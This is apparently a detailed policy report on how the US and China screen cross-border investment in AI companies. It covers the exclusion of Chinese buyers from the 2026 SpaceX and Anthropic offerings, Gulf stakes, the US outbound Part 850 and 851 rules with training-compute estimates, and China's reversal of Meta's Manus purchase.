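According to press reports and court records, investors from LEO Group, a Chinese-owned company, tried to put $50 million into SpaceX in 2021. Company insiders had reportedly advised them not to disclose SpaceX's name. SpaceX canceled the deal when it became public. Iqbaljit Kahlon, an investor close to SpaceX's leadership, reportedly testified that Chinese money was acceptable if it came through offshore vehicles. Other testimony indicated that some Chinese investors held shares directly and appeared on SpaceX's list of owners.

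The known sums are small. The letter repeats a *Financial Times* report of "tens of millions of dollars" in hidden Chinese investment, and even $100 million would have bought about 0.0125 percent of SpaceX at its December 2025 valuation of around $800 billion. But Warren and Kim also say that there is no public figure for total Chinese ownership, and nothing public shows whether these investors gained any influence over the company. They were more concerned about access to unpublished details of SpaceX's contracts and suppliers. They also wanted to know whether the Pentagon had asked CFIUS to examine the investments.

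### Why Chinese investors could not buy at the 2026 offerings

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, four months after the senators' letter. Chan reported in *Chinese, HK investors banned from SpaceX IPO on security grounds* that the lead banks told the other banks in the sale not to accept orders from mainland China or Hong Kong, including those of private banking clients, and cited American limits on exporting critical technology. Shi and Zhou (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO curbs seen as baseless*, published by the state-owned *China Daily*, that the instruction shut out mutual funds, private equity, sovereign funds, family offices and rich individuals.

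The rules were the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of weapons and of technical data about them. Buying a share on a stock exchange transfers neither. The clearest evidence that SpaceX made the decision is a memo from Citigroup, one of the banks in the sale. According to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that summarized Bloomberg's reporting, Citigroup acknowledged in the memo that the law did not forbid share orders by people from ITAR-restricted places. SpaceX had nevertheless told the banks to give them none.

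The memo also listed Lebanon, Russia, Cyprus and Syria among the restricted places. The list is a poor guide to which shareholders threaten American AI. Cyprus belongs to the European Union, and the America First Investment Policy names neither Cyprus nor Lebanon as a foreign adversary. The arms rules restrict exports to both countries for reasons unrelated to AI, and SpaceX and its banks seem to have applied an existing arms-export list to buyers of stock. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are not on the list, so their state funds could order shares while an individual investor in Hong Kong could not.

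Other American law did not require the exclusion either. A small purchase of ordinary shares gives a buyer none of the rights that bring a minority investment before CFIUS. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 limits the sensitive data that companies may give to investors with certain links to China, and *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists it among its risks. But the rule exempts passive investments, including those in publicly traded shares.

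Government pressure is harder to rule out. SpaceX earns billions of dollars from the Pentagon and the spy agencies, and contractors with classified work have to report foreign ownership that could give outsiders influence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* advises that, under the administration's America First policy, CFIUS may start from a presumption that it will refuse Chinese investment in sensitive sectors such as technology. No order requiring SpaceX to reject Chinese buyers has become public. On the available evidence, the company chose to exclude them, probably to avoid trouble with regulators and government customers, and the arms rules provided a convenient explanation.

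Anthropic's offering in November followed the same pattern, though there is less evidence about who made the decision. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), a Russian summary of another Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic excluded institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong, and that several banks refused their orders, citing ITAR, the US arms export rules. Both accounts could be true, but they don't establish whether Anthropic instructed the banks or the banks acted out of caution. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that these rules may cover its models in limited cases, but the rules concern access to technology, which public shareholders don't get.

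OpenAI is likely to impose the same restriction, according to three people cited in *China investors being shut out as some AI firms go public* (2026). If it does, the three best-known American developers to go public will all have excluded Chinese buyers without any published order to do so.

The exclusion cost the sellers almost nothing. Investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were for sale, so other buyers replaced the missing Chinese orders. A Chinese purchase in either offering would not have threatened anyone's control either. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) projected that Musk would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the sale. The reported instructions covered only orders in the offering, so an investor in Hong Kong with an American brokerage account could try to buy the same shares on Nasdaq once trading began.

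### The cases side by side

The table leaves out investors whose participation is known only from a list of names. "None public" means that no review is publicly known, though a confidential one may have taken place.

| Investor | Target | Size | Rights | Known review | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEO Group investors (China) | SpaceX, 2021 | $50 million | Not public | None public | SpaceX canceled the deal |
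| Prosperity7 (Saudi Arabia) | Rain, 2022 | Part of $25 million | Lead investor; details not public | CFIUS | Forced to sell |
| Saudi buyers | FTX's Anthropic shares, 2024 | No purchase | No votes on offer | None public | Anthropic ruled them out |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | FTX's Anthropic shares, 2024 | About $500 million | No votes | None public | Completed |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Cerebras, 2024 | $335 million agreed | Votes dropped during review | CFIUS | Cleared in March 2025 |
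| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, from 2024 | Not public | Not public | None public | Completed |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI, from 2024 | $64.6 billion committed; about 13 percent | Could cut the 2025 round; others not public | None public | Largest known foreign stake |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, 2026 | $3 billion | Not public | None public | Became SpaceX shares |
| Mainland Chinese and Hong Kong investors | SpaceX and Anthropic offerings, 2026 | No allocation | Ordinary public shares | None public | Company or banks refused orders |

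Investors' nationality explains these outcomes better than the rights attached to their shares. Chinese investors could not buy even ordinary shares in a public offering, which would have given them no private information and no meaningful vote, while Japan's SoftBank could buy about an eighth of OpenAI. This fits the administration's stated preference for allies over adversaries, but it is an odd way to protect technology, because a large shareholder from a friendly country has far more opportunity to learn about it than a small public shareholder from China.

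Saudi investors don't clearly belong to either group. CFIUS forced one out of a chip start-up in 2023, Anthropic refused others in 2024, and xAI accepted $3 billion in 2026. Three cases are too few to show why the outcomes differed. The change of president is an obvious explanation, since the Trump administration has courted Gulf investment, but the target companies also differed, and perhaps the investors' rights did too.

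There is similarly little evidence that officials tolerate Gulf money as long as it carries no voting rights. The evidence is G42's stake in Cerebras and Mubadala's purchase from FTX, and only the first is known to have gone before CFIUS. MGX's terms are secret. MGX may have made a confidential filing, perhaps with conditions attached, or accepted terms that kept it outside the rules. Because CFIUS reviews are confidential, outsiders can't tell which, or know whether the committee has ever refused a Gulf fund's investment in a frontier developer.

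It also may overstate the importance of company decisions relative to government ones. A company's refusal can leak from many banks and investors, while a deal that CFIUS quietly discourages may leave no trace. Even so, companies made the decision in most known refusals. Anthropic blocked the Saudi buyers in 2024, and SpaceX canceled the LEO deal and later excluded Chinese buyers. Companies can change their choices when they need money or get a new chief executive, and nobody outside has a right to appeal.

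### The dispute over Gulf money

Critics of the Gulf stakes object first to who the investors are. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, replied that the paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, a repressive monarchy, owns part of Anthropic. The charge of a double standard is fair, but it doesn't by itself show that the stake is dangerous, since a small shareholder without voting rights can't order Anthropic to sell surveillance tools to Abu Dhabi's police.

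The danger is more likely to come from dependence. A developer that expects to need another $10 billion next year has reason to avoid offending a fund that could supply it, whatever the fund's voting rights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this risk in 2025 when he told staff why the company would seek Gulf money anyway. A fund with such influence could ask for a data center in its home country or early access to a model without writing either request into a shareholder agreement.

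Gulf states also do business with China. In May 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Prosperity7, the Aramco fund that had been forced out of Rain, was investing in Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. Critics see this as a reason to deny such a fund access to American designs. Supporters of Gulf investment can argue from the same case that Saudi money turned away from a California company may instead finance an American developer's competitors. But Prosperity7 might have invested in Zhipu anyway, since a fund of its size can easily back companies in both countries.

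The practical argument for accepting the money is that frontier AI costs more than most private investors can provide. This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. In OpenAI's round of early 2026, MGX and every other investor outside the three largest together put in only about $12 billion. Even before its public offering, Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised. Neither company would have to stop building frontier AI if it lost a Gulf fund as an investor today, though a younger developer that cannot yet sell shares to the public might.

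Supporters also argue that investment ties the Gulf to American technology, because a fund with billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic loses money if Chinese developers overtake them. Their usual example is G42, which sold its Chinese holdings and promised to remove equipment made by China's Huawei. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that both governments supported. But G42 made these concessions mainly because it needed American chips and cloud services. Washington could demand similar promises as a condition of chip exports without letting an Emirati fund own part of an American developer.

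Such bargaining could also affect the reviews. The law firm O'Melveny advises clients to consider whether the investor's home country is negotiating a trade deal with the administration, whether officials could use the CFIUS process as leverage, and whether the investor would accept terms that give the American government an economic stake in the company. Gulf governments negotiate with Washington over chips, arms and investment at the same time. If one of their funds gets approval as part of a wider bargain, the approval is weaker evidence that officials found the investment safe.

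## What Americans may not invest in abroad, and how the rule is enforced

The outbound program has no counterpart to CFIUS's deal-by-deal review, so American investors have to apply its rule for themselves.

The rule began with Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2023. Biden declared a national emergency over "countries of concern" that seek sensitive technologies for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber purposes. The order named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) implements the order. These regulations, known as Part 850 after their place in the federal code, took effect on January 2, 2025 and still apply. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed replacing them with a much stricter Part 851.

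### Who has to comply

Part 850 applies to every "U.S. person". The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, according to the regulation's text as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. For example, a Chinese citizen who buys into a Shanghai start-up while visiting San Francisco is a U.S. person for that purchase.

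American companies are also responsible for the foreign entities they control. A company is the parent of a foreign entity if it holds more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power, or if it is the entity's general partner or investment adviser. The parent must report the entity's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to stop any deal that the rule would forbid an American to make. An American executive at an independent foreign fund has the narrower duty of not taking part in directing such deals.

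The Treasury offers neither clearance nor advisory opinions, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), so investors cannot get an official answer beforehand on whether a deal is legal. Where the rule requires investors to notify the Treasury of a deal, they are not asking for its permission.

Liability depends on what the investor knew. An investor counts as knowing a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable or has "reason to know" it, so it can't avoid liability by declining to ask. If Larkspur, the fictional Californian developer, wants to buy a fifth of a Shanghai start-up, it has to find out what the start-up builds, for whom, and with how much computing power. The duty to report can also continue after the deal closes.

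### Which deals and companies fall under the rule

A covered transaction is a deal that the rule can ban or make notifiable, and the typical example is buying shares. Part 850 also covers obtaining rights to acquire shares later, and converting those rights into shares. An ordinary bank loan is outside the rule, but a loan that gives the lender a share of profits or a seat on the board counts as an investment.

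Some covered transactions involve no purchase of shares. An American company can come under the rule by setting up a Chinese subsidiary that will develop covered technology, or by forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner to do so, even in a third country. An American's investment in a foreign venture fund may also be covered if the investor knows the fund is likely to back Chinese companies in AI, chips or quantum technology, and the fund then makes a deal that would be covered if an American made it.

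The rule applies only when the other party to the deal is a covered foreign person, usually a Chinese person or company that works on one of the technologies in the rule. A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, principal place of business or legal registration in China, or if Chinese people or companies hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. A company also counts if the Chinese government has the power to direct its management, whatever the size of the government's stake.

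A holding company outside China can also be a covered foreign person. Suppose a Cayman Islands company owns part of a Shanghai AI developer and gets 80 percent of its revenue from that developer. Part 850 covers the Cayman company because that is more than half of its revenue. The same test applies to net income, capital spending and operating expenses. A holding company with stakes in several Chinese developers adds together the amounts attributable to each, leaving out any below $50,000.

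### Which AI systems Part 850 covers

The rule sorts AI investments by the system's purpose and its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Ground | Investor must report | Banned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance | System designed for such a use | System designed only for such a use, or the company intends it for one |
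| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Company intends the system for any of these | Not on this ground |
| Training compute, any system | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^24 operations |

Any one of these grounds is enough for the rule to apply. Investors must report an investment in a company developing a small model to steer warehouse robots, even if the company trained it on a single computer. They may not invest in a company developing a general chatbot trained with more than 10^25 operations, even if the company has never worked with a military. The rule normally doesn't cover a shop-assistant chatbot trained with less than 10^23 operations.

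A deal that would otherwise only have to be reported is banned if the company is on any of several government lists. One is Commerce's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special licenses to receive American technology. The others name military users and sanctioned organizations.

A company may count as a model's developer if it substantially modifies someone else's model for a product it sells. Building an application on an unmodified outside model does not make a company a developer. Fine-tuning a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use does not either, unless that use is in a sensitive field such as surveillance or robot control.

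Part 850 treats chips similarly. It bans investment in companies that design or make the most advanced chips and requires investors to report investments in other chip companies. It also bans nearly all investment in quantum computing.

### Working out a model's training compute

Developers seldom publish their training compute, but an investor can estimate it from two figures that they publish more often. The usual approximation is

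training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

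The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeek-V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

DeepSeek's training compute was 33 times the reporting threshold and a third of the threshold for a ban. If compute were the only test, an American could have legally bought a stake in DeepSeek but would have had to report it to the Treasury.

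Z.ai published the same two figures for GLM-5, which it released in February 2026. The table sets both models beside two invented ones.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Result on compute alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small invented model | 1.5 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^22 | Outside the rule |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Report |
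| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Report |
| Large invented model | 60 billion | 40 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 | Banned |

Calculating a model's training compute is only a first step in determining whether an investment is legal. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, on the Entity List in January 2025. While the company stays there, any American investment in it that falls under Part 850 is illegal, however much compute its models took to train.

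The estimate is also too rough to settle a close case. It covers the main training run but not the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason, write code or follow instructions. If those stages increased GLM-5's computation by half, its total would be about 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold for a ban. The threshold provisions contain no method for counting this additional computation. An investor considering a deal near the threshold would need the developer's own records, and a start-up raising money for its first large training run could provide only a plan.

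### What Congress changed in December 2025

Until the COINS Act became law on December 18, 2025, the program rested on a presidential emergency order, which a later president could have withdrawn. The Act gives the program express statutory authority. HSF Kramer (2026) reads this as evidence that both parties are worried about American capital going to countries of concern. The Act also requires the Treasury to write new regulations by March 13, 2027, and its changes take effect only when those regulations do, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

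Congress listed five fields: chips, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at least five times the speed of sound. The Treasury sets the technical limits. It may also add other technologies after consulting congressional committees and the public (*Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*, 2026), and has already proposed adding biotechnology.

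The new list of countries includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as well as China. It also names Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, although the Treasury acknowledges in its fact sheet that Venezuela does not currently meet the definition (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). The additions probably matter little for frontier AI, since none of the added countries has a developer close to the American or Chinese leaders.

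Congress also authorized $150 million a year for the program in 2026 and 2027, along with power to hire staff, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*. An authorization permits spending up to that amount, but Congress still has to provide the money separately.

### The flat ban on AI

Part 851 would forbid Americans from investing in a covered foreign person that develops any AI system. It would remove the compute thresholds, and investors could no longer make a smaller AI deal and report it.

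The proposal calls these systems "super intelligence systems", following President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026, which renamed AI. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the Treasury's draft applies the term to practically everything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The ban would therefore cover a start-up that makes parcel-sorting robots as well as one training a rival to Claude.

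The table applies both rules to six otherwise ordinary private Chinese companies in which Larkspur wants to buy shares. The Pentagon list in the last row is the Section 1260H list of companies that the Defense Department links to China's armed forces.

| What the company makes | Part 850, in force | Part 851, as proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer-service chatbot trained with 10^22 operations | Outside the rule | Banned |
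| Warehouse robots running a model of the same size | Report | Banned |
| A general model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations | Report | Banned |
| A general model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Older types of chip | Report | Report |
| The same chips, by a company on the Pentagon list | Report | Banned |

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, explains that the Treasury would drop the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single number to distinguish the advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 supports this reasoning, since it competed with leading American models of its day using a third of the compute that would have triggered a ban. As developers build more capable models with the same compute, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Part 850 requires the Treasury to reassess its thresholds periodically, but a new number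 would soon have the same problem.

A threshold also gives a developer some reason to stay below it, or to move work into training stages that the usual estimate leaves out. And it requires an investor to establish a technical fact about a private foreign company that may prefer not to disclose it. The flat ban removes all of these difficulties.

The flat ban treats very different companies alike. The Treasury could have lowered the threshold for a ban to 10^24 operations, which would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 and left the parcel-sorting robot under the reporting rule. That threshold would have needed revision too, but it would have kept the ban more focused on frontier models. The flat ban makes more sense as a way to slow Chinese AI in general, including robots and drones with obvious military uses, than as a way to keep American money out of the few companies training the most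 capable models.

The Treasury would also lose information. Under Part 850, investors tell it which smaller Chinese AI companies are raising American money. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by making biotechnology deals notifiable, so that officials could learn about the risks before banning anything. Officials have received reports on AI deals for nearly two years, and the proposal would end the lawful deals that produce them.

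### Wider tests for which companies are Chinese

A flat ban on AI investment makes it more important to define which companies count as Chinese, and the proposal broadens that definition in two ways.

The test under Part 850 is whether Chinese private owners hold at least half of a company. Part 851 would also cover a company if a Chinese citizen, permanent resident or business has the power to decide how it is run, through shares, a contract or some other arrangement. The change implements the Act's language, which Pillsbury summarizes as extending the rule to foreign persons "subject to the direction or control" of someone in a listed country.

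The proposal would also change the definition of a principal place of business, which is now the place from which managers run the company. It would add the place where the company carries out its main activities, wherever its formal headquarters are.

A hypothetical start-up is registered and managed in Singapore. Two Chinese founders hold 40 percent of the shares and have a contract that lets them choose the chief executive. A subsidiary in Shenzhen does a third of the work and accounts for a third of the company's spending and income. Part 850 probably doesn't cover the start-up, because the Chinese portions of its ownership, spending and income are each below half. Part 851 would cover it because of the founders' contract. If they gave up the contract but moved most of the engineering to Shenzhen, Part 851 would probably still cover it under the new place-of-business test.

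Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid another case like Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up. After Manus moved to Singapore, officials struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the American venture firm Benchmark. The new tests should make such a review easier to defend, but they also require much more work from investors. A share register can show who owns half of a company. To find out who can direct its management, an investor may need to read private contracts and understand the founders' relationships with earlier backers.

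### The Pentagon list, chips and foreign companies

Under the proposal, a reportable deal would become illegal if the company or one of its affiliates were on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. This would add little in AI, because the flat ban would already cover any listed company that develops an AI system. It would have more effect on chips, where reportable deals would remain.

The chip rules would also cover more of the equipment in AI data centers. Rhodium Group reports that Part 851 would ban investment in makers of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors, and makers of optical components that carry data between machines. Americans would have to report investments in makers of the fast connections used in supercomputers. Chinese AI developers need this hardware, so the provisions could affect even those that never seek American investors.

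American executives at foreign companies would also have to notify the Treasury personally of any reportable deal they knowingly direct. Today they need only stay out of banned deals. A European fund with an American partner might respond by taking that partner off every China deal, and it might hesitate to hire another American.

### The $50,000 question

*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, an Associated Press report (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), says that the new rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. If so, the minimum is new, because Part 850's definition of a covered transaction has no minimum value. Part 850 does include a $50,000 figure, but it determines which Chinese holdings a company adds together when testing whether more than half of its revenue or spending is Chinese.

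The present rule has no safe harbor for investments under $50,000. Such an exemption would cover very little anyway, because frontier developers raise billions of dollars and early investors in a promising start-up rarely put in less than $50,000.

### The arguments over the rule

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends the proposal as a way to stop adversaries from using American investment to develop technologies that threaten national security. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". On this view, it would be inconsistent to stop an American company from selling advanced chips to a Chinese laboratory while an American fund pays the laboratory's staff and introduces it to customers. Singleton also sees value in showing markets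 that Washington is watching where American capital goes.

The argument is most persuasive for investors who give a company practical help as well as money. The flat ban goes further than the argument supports, because it would also cover a small private stake whose owner never speaks to the founders.

Investors and their lawyers complain most about the work of complying. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk". In *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), WilmerHale expects heavier obligations for funds and financial institutions with business in China. But one part of the work would become easier, because investors would not have to estimate training compute. Investing in a company that is plainly Chinese and plainly develops AI would always be prohibited.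 The hard cases would be companies with mixed ownership and ordinary businesses that have built some AI into their products. As more software includes AI, a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop AI could come close to a ban on venture investment in Chinese technology.

Another objection is that the rule could help competitors from other countries. The Congressional Research Service (2026) records concern that American companies could lose market share in China. If a French or Emirati fund can buy the stake that an American fund has to refuse, the Chinese developer still gets its money and only the American fund loses. The Treasury seems to take this objection seriously, at least in biotechnology, where it worries that European drug companies will have access to Chinese research that American ones cannot get. Rhodium Group expects Washington to respond by pressing its trading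 partners to adopt similar rules, using the economic-security clauses in recent trade deals. Supporters of the rule can reply that American investors bring contacts and a reputation that other investors do not. How far that is true of AI depends on the Chinese developers themselves.

Investors also have to judge how long a strict policy will last. The administration has made deals with Beijing over trade and technology, and Rhodium Group warns companies not to take those deals as permission to form AI partnerships. The administration has also sent mixed signals on Russia, which the Treasury named a country of concern only days after Trump waived sanctions on it. Ryan Majerus, a former American trade official, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process". The public can comment until December 7, 2026, and the Treasury may still change the draft before the March deadline.

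### About a hundred reports in 21 months

The US Treasury's proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), gives the best public figures on how the program has worked. In the program's first 21 months or so, the Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. The Treasury also answered more than 50 frequently asked questions and opened an online portal for filing.

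That is about 57 notifications a year, compared with the 347 filings that CFIUS handled in 2025. One possible reason for the low number is that many American investors had already left Chinese technology before the rule existed. Others may have dropped deals because of the rule, used an exemption, or made reportable investments without notifying the government. The total does not distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for the rule's success.

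The figures also exclude any investments the rule has deterred, which would be the program's most important effect, because an investor who obeys the ban files no report. Nobody outside the firms concerned knows how many American offers to Chinese developers the rule has prevented. The Treasury says it has been closely monitoring deals that were "either potentially prohibited or not notified", so it has probably looked into more cases than it has made public.

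### The Amidi penalty

The Treasury has published one penalty, a $200,000 fine against Amidi, LLC, an American company that is also the parent of the organization behind Plug and Play Tech Center. On April 19, 2025, less than four months after the rule took effect, a Chinese fund that was a subsidiary of Amidi put about $92,478 into Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, a private company known as Noematrix that develops AI and robots. Amidi did not report the investment (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) dates the penalty to July 2026, three months before the Treasury announced it on October 7.

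The investment by Amidi's Chinese subsidiary was legal, but Amidi broke the rules by failing to report it. The announcement does not identify which provision made the investment reportable, but Noematrix's work on robots suggests it was the one on systems that control them. If Part 851 had been in force, Amidi would have had to try to stop the investment.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. US Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* gives the earlier fixed sum as $368,136, and PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025) gives the 2025 sum as $377,700. Twice Amidi's investment is $184,956, so the fixed sum applied. The fine was about 53 percent of the 2025 maximum and a little over twice the amount invested. A later inflation adjustment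 could make the percentage slightly lower.

The Treasury found the deal through its own routine monitoring of compliance and the market. That probably counted against Amidi, because the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* stresses prompt and complete self-disclosure as a factor in setting penalties. The department has also opened a public tip line.

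Treasury officials noticed that a Chinese fund had invested less than $100,000 inside China, traced the investment to an American parent, and pursued the case. An American venture firm with subsidiaries in China can no longer assume that a deal is safe because it is small.

The $200,000 fine may be enough to make companies report. An investor who files a notice pays some legal fees and gives up a little privacy but keeps the stake, so even a modest chance of being fined is a good reason to file.

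Investors give up more under a ban than under a reporting rule, so the Amidi case, which involved a reporting failure and no breach of a ban, is little evidence of whether they will comply with one. Suppose a fund could put $50 million into a Chinese frontier developer and expects a profit of $40 million. The maximum civil penalty would be $100 million. If fines were the only deterrent, the deal would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught and fined the maximum reached 40 percent. In practice, the fund would risk more than a fine. A willful violation is a crime under the emergency-powers law behind Part 850, and a fund that broke the ban would find it harder to raise money from pension funds and universities.

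We also can't work out the chance of detection from a single success, because the number of unreported deals is unknown. Finding one is a respectable start if Americans failed to report five in the program's first 21 months, but close to nothing if they failed to report 500. The deals that matter most for frontier AI may be the hardest to find, because investors with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake can afford good lawyers and several layers of foreign funds. Finding those deals will depend on how much of the authorized $150 million a year Congress provides, and on whether the Treasury spends it on investigators who can trace ownership through other countries.

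## China's controls on its AI companies and the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026 China used its inbound screening rules to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Stricter outbound rules took effect on July 1.

### The inbound review

The Foreign Investment Security Review Measures have been in force since January 2021. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce jointly lead the review system, and an office inside the NDRC handles the cases. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the Measures cover new businesses, purchases of shares or assets, and purchases on a stock exchange, whether foreigners invest directly or through other companies.

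Foreign investors must file before making any investment in defense industries or near military sites. In other fields that matter to national security, they must file only if they would gain actual control. Those fields include important information technology, internet services and "key technologies", categories that together could cover almost any AI company.

Under the Measures, even a minority investor has control if it can materially influence the board or shareholders through its votes, or can materially influence the company's business decisions, staffing, finances or technology.

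The office has 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 more for a general review and another 60 for a special review, which it can extend. Without an extension, the three reviews can take up to 105 working days, or about five months. The office can clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. Investors may consult officials before filing and may change or withdraw the deal during the review. If the office prohibits a deal that has already closed, the parties have to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

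The investor can't challenge the decision through administrative reconsideration or a lawsuit. Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis on the legal site Chambers. The office also doesn't have to publish its reasons. In the United States, the Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems at least got summaries of the American evidence and a court hearing. When Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business, a committee published its reasoning and the Supreme Court explained why it upheld the law.

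The Chambers analysis argues that a bare prohibition probably follows private talks in which the investor failed to persuade officials or rejected their conditions. The procedure allows such talks, but the published Manus decision doesn't indicate whether they took place. Private talks also don't help the next company work out what the office would have accepted.

### Instructions about American money

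Bloomberg reported in 2026 that Chinese officials had told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get government approval before accepting American investment. Moonshot and StepFun are start-ups that train large models, and ByteDance created TikTok.

The reported instructions go well beyond the Measures. An American fund that bought 2 percent of Moonshot, with no board seat or veto, would not normally gain control, so it would have nothing to file under the Measures. Under the instructions, Moonshot would still need permission to take the money. An instruction to a few named companies is also quicker to issue than a regulation and easier to withdraw. Outsiders can't see how officials decide, or whether they have refused anyone.

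An American fund's purchase of Moonshot shares would thus have to satisfy both the US outbound rule and Beijing.

### How Manus began and why it left China

The Chinese entrepreneur Xiao Hong founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that gave users several AI models through one interface. A sister company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed in Singapore in 2023. In March 2025 the group released Manus, an agent (a program that plans a task and carries it out on a computer with little supervision). Demonstration videos spread quickly, and people in China offered as much as 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an invitation to use it.

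Manus's agent runs on language models from Western companies, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). Manus is not itself a frontier AI developer. Its value lies in the software around those models and the engineers who wrote it, so it was an awkward case for both governments' rules.

The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in April 2025, and one of its partners joined the board. The US Treasury then opened an inquiry into the deal under its outbound rule. Manus still had its headquarters in China at the time, so it probably met the rule's test for a Chinese company. It was harder to establish that Manus counted as a developer of an AI system, because its agent ran on other companies' models. The company's later move to Singapore added to the difficulty. The Treasury has published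 no penalty against Benchmark.

In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese staff and stopped serving users in China. Critics call this Singapore-washing, which means moving a Chinese-founded company's registration, staff or technology to Singapore to escape American or Chinese restrictions. Zhou says such moves offer companies foreign capital and looser rules on exports, data and investment, often with continued access to Chinese engineers. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

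The move was controversial in China. Critics complained that a company built by Chinese engineers on Chinese infrastructure had cut its ties with China as soon as it had American money, according to *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

### The sale to Meta and the order to undo it

Manus announced on December 29, 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company published a price. Bloomberg put it at $2 billion and Axios at about $2.5 billion, while *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech* repeats a *Wall Street Journal* range of $2 billion to $3 billion. Meta told reporters that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" and that Manus would end its operations in China, according to Fortune (2025). Those promises would have reassured Washington, but Beijing also learned from them that the company was leaving for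 good.

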